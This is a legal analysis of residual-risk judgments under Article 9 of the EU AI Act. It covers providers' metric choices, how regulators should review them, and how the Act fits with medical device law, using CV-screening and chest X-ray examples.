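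Even a finished standard cited in the Official Journal may not protect a provider's choice of limit. The presumption of conformity applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement, and a standard that sets no acceptable risk levels can hardly show that 8% is low enough. Göhsl likewise expects courts to still examine individual thresholds.

The European Commission could fill part of the gap with its guidance on compliance, which it had still not issued in May. It said in a January notice, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), that it planned to develop that guidance during the year.

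### How a judgment can go wrong

The simplest way to manipulate the result is to set the limit after seeing the test. A provider that finds a rate of 9% could decide that 10% was acceptable all along. Article 9(8) addresses this by requiring the provider to define its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing. A provider may have good reasons to revise a limit later, but it should record the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change so that others can judge whether the change was justified.

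Providers can also choose a flattering metric, a practice that Göhsl calls "metrics shopping". Suppose that 18,000 qualified younger people also apply and that the software wrongly rejects 4% of them, or 720. Adding the 180 wrongly rejected older applicants gives 900 wrongful rejections among 20,000 people, or 4.5%. The provider could truthfully report this overall rate, which is well below its 8% limit, even though the rate for applicants over 50 is 9%.

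Dividing up the hazards can have a similar effect. If biased training data leads the software to wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants over 50, the provider might list "bias against long careers" and "bias against old qualifications" as two hazards of 4% each. Both would pass the 6% limit without any improvement to the software. The system would fail an overall limit only if that limit were below 8%.

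### How regulators and courts should review it

Reviewers can make mistakes too. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and they judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Göhsl fears that regulators and judges with little technical training will be especially prone to these biases, and that providers will become too cautious in response.

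Göhsl proposes a remedy from company law, the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a court does not second-guess a risky decision that directors made in good faith, on sufficient information and in the company's interest. Göhsl would apply the first two conditions to Article 9. A regulator would check whether the provider gathered enough information, explained its choice of metrics, documented its reasoning and had an organisation capable of the task. The regulator would not fault the provider's judgment merely because harm followed.

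Göhsl acknowledges that the business judgment rule was not designed for duties that protect outsiders, but considers the problem of hindsight similar enough. This understates the difference between shareholders and outsiders. Directors mainly risk the money of shareholders, who invested in the company and share its profits, whereas applicants over 50 did not choose the software provider and gain nothing when it saves €200,000. The rule also normally does not protect directors with a personal stake in the decision, and a provider always has a financial stake in how much risk it declares acceptable.

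Full deference to the provider would also weaken Article 9, which requires both a careful process and an acceptable residual risk. A provider could consult experts, keep excellent records and still set a risk limit that permits unlawful discrimination.

To avoid hindsight bias, a regulator should judge the provider's forecasts by the information that was reasonably available at the time. If nobody could have predicted that the document reader would drop old jobs, the provider should not face a penalty for missing it. But the regulator need not defer to the provider on whether a 9% rate of wrongful rejection is acceptable, because that is a question of values and rights, on which the provider has no special authority.

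In the CV case, the regulator could start by asking for the dated record of the 6% and 8% limits and the reasons for them. It could then ask for the error rates by age group, recalculate the overall rate and see how the result changes with a price other than €5,000. Groups that represent older workers could tell the regulator about harms that the provider's figures leave out.

The regulator can also act without proving a past mistake. The provider must keep its risk management up to date, so a risk that looked acceptable at launch may stop being acceptable when new data arrives. Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority can require measures even against a high-risk system that complies with the Act, if it still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

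## Medical devices: the older rules and how the two fit together

Manufacturers of medical devices were judging residual risk long before the AI Act. The rules they follow are in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or MDR), and much of the wording resembles that of Article 9. A separate regulation, the IVDR, has very similar rules for laboratory tests. The manufacturer of an AI device is normally also its provider under the AI Act.

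### What device law requires

Under point 1 of the MDR's Annex I, a device must be safe and effective, and its risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". The risk of surgery might therefore be acceptable for a pacemaker but not for an implant that treats mild snoring. Point 8 applies the same test to all known and foreseeable risks and side effects, and also counts benefits to the user.

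Under point 2, the duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" means that the manufacturer must keep reducing a risk until a further reduction would worsen the benefit–risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, from international guidance. Lowering the unit's power makes it less dangerous, but below a certain level it stops working, so the manufacturer does not have to lower the power that far.

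Point 3 requires a risk management system, and point 4 sets out the measures and the final judgment. The table compares these rules with Article 9.

| Point | MDR, Annex I | AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected interests | Health and safety | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Process | Continuous and iterative, over the whole lifecycle | The same |
| What to identify | Known and foreseeable hazards | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks |
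| Foreseeable misuse | Evaluate and control | Evaluate; the duty to control is less clear |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible", without worsening the benefit–risk ratio | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Order of measures | Design, protection, information, in an express "order of priority" | Similar list, order only implied |
| Residual risk | Each hazard and overall, "judged acceptable" | Each hazard and overall, "judged to be acceptable" |
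| Benefit to weigh against risk | Benefit to the patient or user | None named |
| Information | Any residual risks | The information Article 13 requires |

Device law is clearer on several points that are uncertain under Article 9. It requires manufacturers to control the risks of foreseeable misuse, not just estimate them, and forbids them to rely on a warning when a safer design is possible. The most important difference is the benefit test, under which manufacturers weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits.

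### What ISO 14971 adds

The MDR does not explain how to carry out these steps, so manufacturers commonly use ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. Under the standard, a manufacturer first writes a plan that includes its risk acceptability criteria. It then traces how each hazard could lead to harm, estimates the risk, chooses controls and checks that they work. The manufacturer keeps the results in a risk management file, where an outside assessor can follow each hazard from its discovery to the final judgment.

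ISO 14971 does not set acceptable risk levels either. Manufacturers of heart valves and thermometers follow the same steps but set their own limits. If a risk exceeds the limit and further reduction is not practicable, the standard lets the manufacturer examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. The MDR goes further, because points 1 and 8 require every risk, including those within the manufacturer's limits, to be acceptable in light of the benefits.

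### The dispute over "reasonably practicable"

An earlier European edition of ISO 14971 treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could take cost into account. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the European Commission objected in 2010. An annex to the 2012 edition clarified that manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

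Before the objection, manufacturers commonly scored risks by probability and severity and did nothing more about those with the lowest scores. After the change, they had no obvious point at which to stop reducing risk, and an industry group of notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess devices before sale, complained about this. Some consultants advised clients to keep considering costs but to record them in a separate document. In practice, assessors came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible.

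The device laws in force at the time did not define "as far as possible". The definition in point 2 came with the MDR in 2017, and it protects a device's benefits without mentioning cost. Later ISO guidance gave cost a limited role again, mainly because a safety measure could make a device so expensive that patients can no longer get it and so lose its benefits. The same guidance warns manufacturers not to use economic arguments to justify unnecessary risk.

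The dispute is weak evidence of what Article 9 means. It concerned a phrase that the negotiators removed from Article 9, and the Commission's objection was not a court ruling. Fraser and Bello y Villarino even saw an advantage in "technically feasible" because the Commission had no record of interpreting those words literally. But the removal of the strict phrase does not show that the legislators wanted ALARP instead.

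The dispute is better evidence of how companies behave under a rule with no clear limit. They still weigh costs, but they may leave them out of the file that regulators read. A literal reading of "technically feasible" could have the same effect, so regulators have good reason to ask AI providers openly about costs, even if cost is not a valid excuse.

### How much Article 9 borrows from device law

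Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the 2021 proposal closely followed the MDR's wording but left out the benefit–risk ratio, for reasons they could not determine. The draft standard prEN 18228 also draws on medical device standards. CEN-CENELEC based it on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management" and took its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971. Its statement that it requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable risk levels matches a sentence in ISO 14971 almost word for word.

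Göhsl, by contrast, finds that the final wording of Article 9 is not based on the risk management concepts in other EU laws such as the MDR. This is largely right about how far a provider must reduce risk, because the final text contains neither the phrase "as far as possible" nor a benefit–risk ratio. But it is too broad as a description of the whole Article, because the iterative process, the sequence of measures and the double test for individual and overall residual risk survived the negotiations and have close counterparts in the MDR.

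Göhsl also cites the MDR to support the proposal to weigh a system's usefulness under Article 9. The history offers little support for this. If Article 9 comes from device law, its drafters could have copied the benefit test but did not. If it has another origin, the MDR is weak evidence of what "acceptable" means in the AI Act. Device law is therefore a good source of methods for Article 9, but a poor basis for reading a benefit test into it.

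### Which AI devices fall under both laws

The MDR and the IVDR are both listed in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so Article 9 applies directly to high-risk AI devices. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of experts from national authorities, and the AI Board, made up of national representatives, published joint guidance on the overlap. The guidance, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (MDCG 2025-6), answers manufacturers' common questions. It is not legally binding, and it predates the 2026 amendment that postponed Article 9.

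According to *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), OpenRegulatory's guide to the document of that name, most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the Act. That includes most diagnostic software, since the MDR generally puts software that informs diagnosis in a class that requires a notified body. The AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR. Manufacturers may build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality system, technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring, as long as they fully meet both sets of requirements.

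Article 9(10) is the legal basis for combining risk management under the two sets of rules. The manufacturer does not have to run parallel processes, but must still meet all of Article 9's requirements.

### One process for diagnostic software

Suppose a manufacturer develops software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer, and trains it mostly on scans of men. The software clears the scans it classifies as normal, and radiologists read only the rest. In a trial, 800 men and 200 women have lung cancer. The table shows how many cancers go undetected, assuming the number of false alarms stays the same.

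| Method | Missed in men | Missed in women | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without the software | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 200 |
| First version | 64 (8%) | 52 (26%) | 116 |
| Version retrained on more scans of women | 64 (8%) | 30 (15%) | 94 |

In a combined process, the manufacturer writes one plan and keeps one risk management file. Before the trial, the manufacturer sets a maximum miss rate for each group and for all patients together. To cover fundamental rights, it also sets a limit on the difference in miss rate between groups. Both ISO 14971 and Article 9(8) call for limits set in advance.

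The first version has a favourable benefit–risk ratio overall because it misses 84 fewer cancers than radiologists working alone, but it misses 12 more in women. Even under device law, the manufacturer cannot use the overall total to justify the additional missed cancers in women. Retraining finds another 22 cancers in women without harming men, so the MDR requires it to reduce risk further. The MDR's rules on clinical evaluation also require the manufacturer to specify the device's intended patient groups. If those groups include women, good results in men are not enough evidence that women benefit.

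The manufacturer could instead limit the first version to men. This would protect women from the software's errors, but it would also deny them any improvement in diagnosis. Under a combined process, the manufacturer would have to treat that exclusion as a fundamental-rights issue as well as a way to remove a safety risk.

After retraining, both groups do better than they would without the software, so the benefit–risk ratio is favourable for each. But the software still misses cancer almost twice as often in women as in men. If the rate for women were 8%, it would miss 16 of their cancers instead of 30. Article 9 adds to device law by requiring the manufacturer to record the unequal error rate as a possible interference with the right to non-discrimination, investigate its cause and explain why any remaining difference is acceptable.

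The remedy depends on why the software still performs worse for women. If the training data contains too few women, the manufacturer can collect more of their scans. More data may not help much if breast tissue makes some tumours harder to see on an X-ray. The manufacturer could then require a radiologist to read every woman's scan as well. Hospitals would save less time, but patients would lose nothing, so the manufacturer would have no easy reason under either law to reject the measure if it finds more cancers.

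Making the software more sensitive for women is a harder case. Suppose the change would find ten more cancers but send 2,000 healthy women for CT scans, exposing them to radiation and sometimes to unnecessary biopsies. Under the MDR, the manufacturer may reject the change if it worsens the benefit–risk ratio. Article 9 has no such ratio, but the extra scans are a risk to health, so the manufacturer can count them when it judges the overall residual risk. The two laws may lead to the same result whenever the benefit and the harm both concern patients' health. Neither law requires the manufacturer to close the gap in sensitivity by making the software worse for men.

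Once it has chosen its measures, the manufacturer explains in the file why the medical benefits justify the remaining risks to patients, as part of its MDR assessment. For Article 9, it also explains why the overall residual risk is acceptable, including the risk to equal treatment. It cannot use the cancers found in men to offset unlawful discrimination against women.

Hospitals receive more information than they would under the AI Act alone, because the MDR requires the manufacturer to tell users about any residual risks. The instructions should therefore give the miss rates for men and women, not just a general warning about accuracy. The notified body also checks compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements as part of its device assessment, so this manufacturer, unlike the CV-screening provider, must pass an outside assessment before it can sell the product.

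After launch, the manufacturer keeps tracking results by sex. If a hospital's newer X-ray machines raise the miss rate for women, the manufacturer must reassess the risk under both laws, even if the overall rate still looks good.

### The proposal to move medical devices to Section B

Article 9 might never apply directly to this software. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) is meant to simplify the device rules. It would also move the MDR and the IVDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, according to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Article 9 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further legal act to bring them in.

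The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. Parliament had tried to make the same change through the Digital Omnibus, but the Council preferred to apply both laws in parallel and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association. Parliament's public health committee has adopted a position on the separate device reform that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a final text. Until they do, devices stay in Section A, and Article 9 is due to apply to high-risk devices from August 2028.

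MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supports the move, using cancer-detection software as an example. The software's manufacturer must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, and the paper argues that a separate AI procedure would duplicate this work without making patients safer. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes the earlier attempt in the Digital Omnibus, objecting that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both associations' members have a commercial interest in the matter, TÜV-Verband's in independent testing and MedTech Europe's in fewer procedures.

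The industry's argument is strongest on physical safety. In the X-ray example, the MDR alone requires the manufacturer to retrain the first version and disclose the remaining risk. It does not clearly require the manufacturer to justify the difference between 8% and 15% once both groups benefit. If devices move to Section B, the risk assessment before sale would still cover that difference only if the Commission added an equivalent of Article 9's fundamental-rights duty to the device rules.
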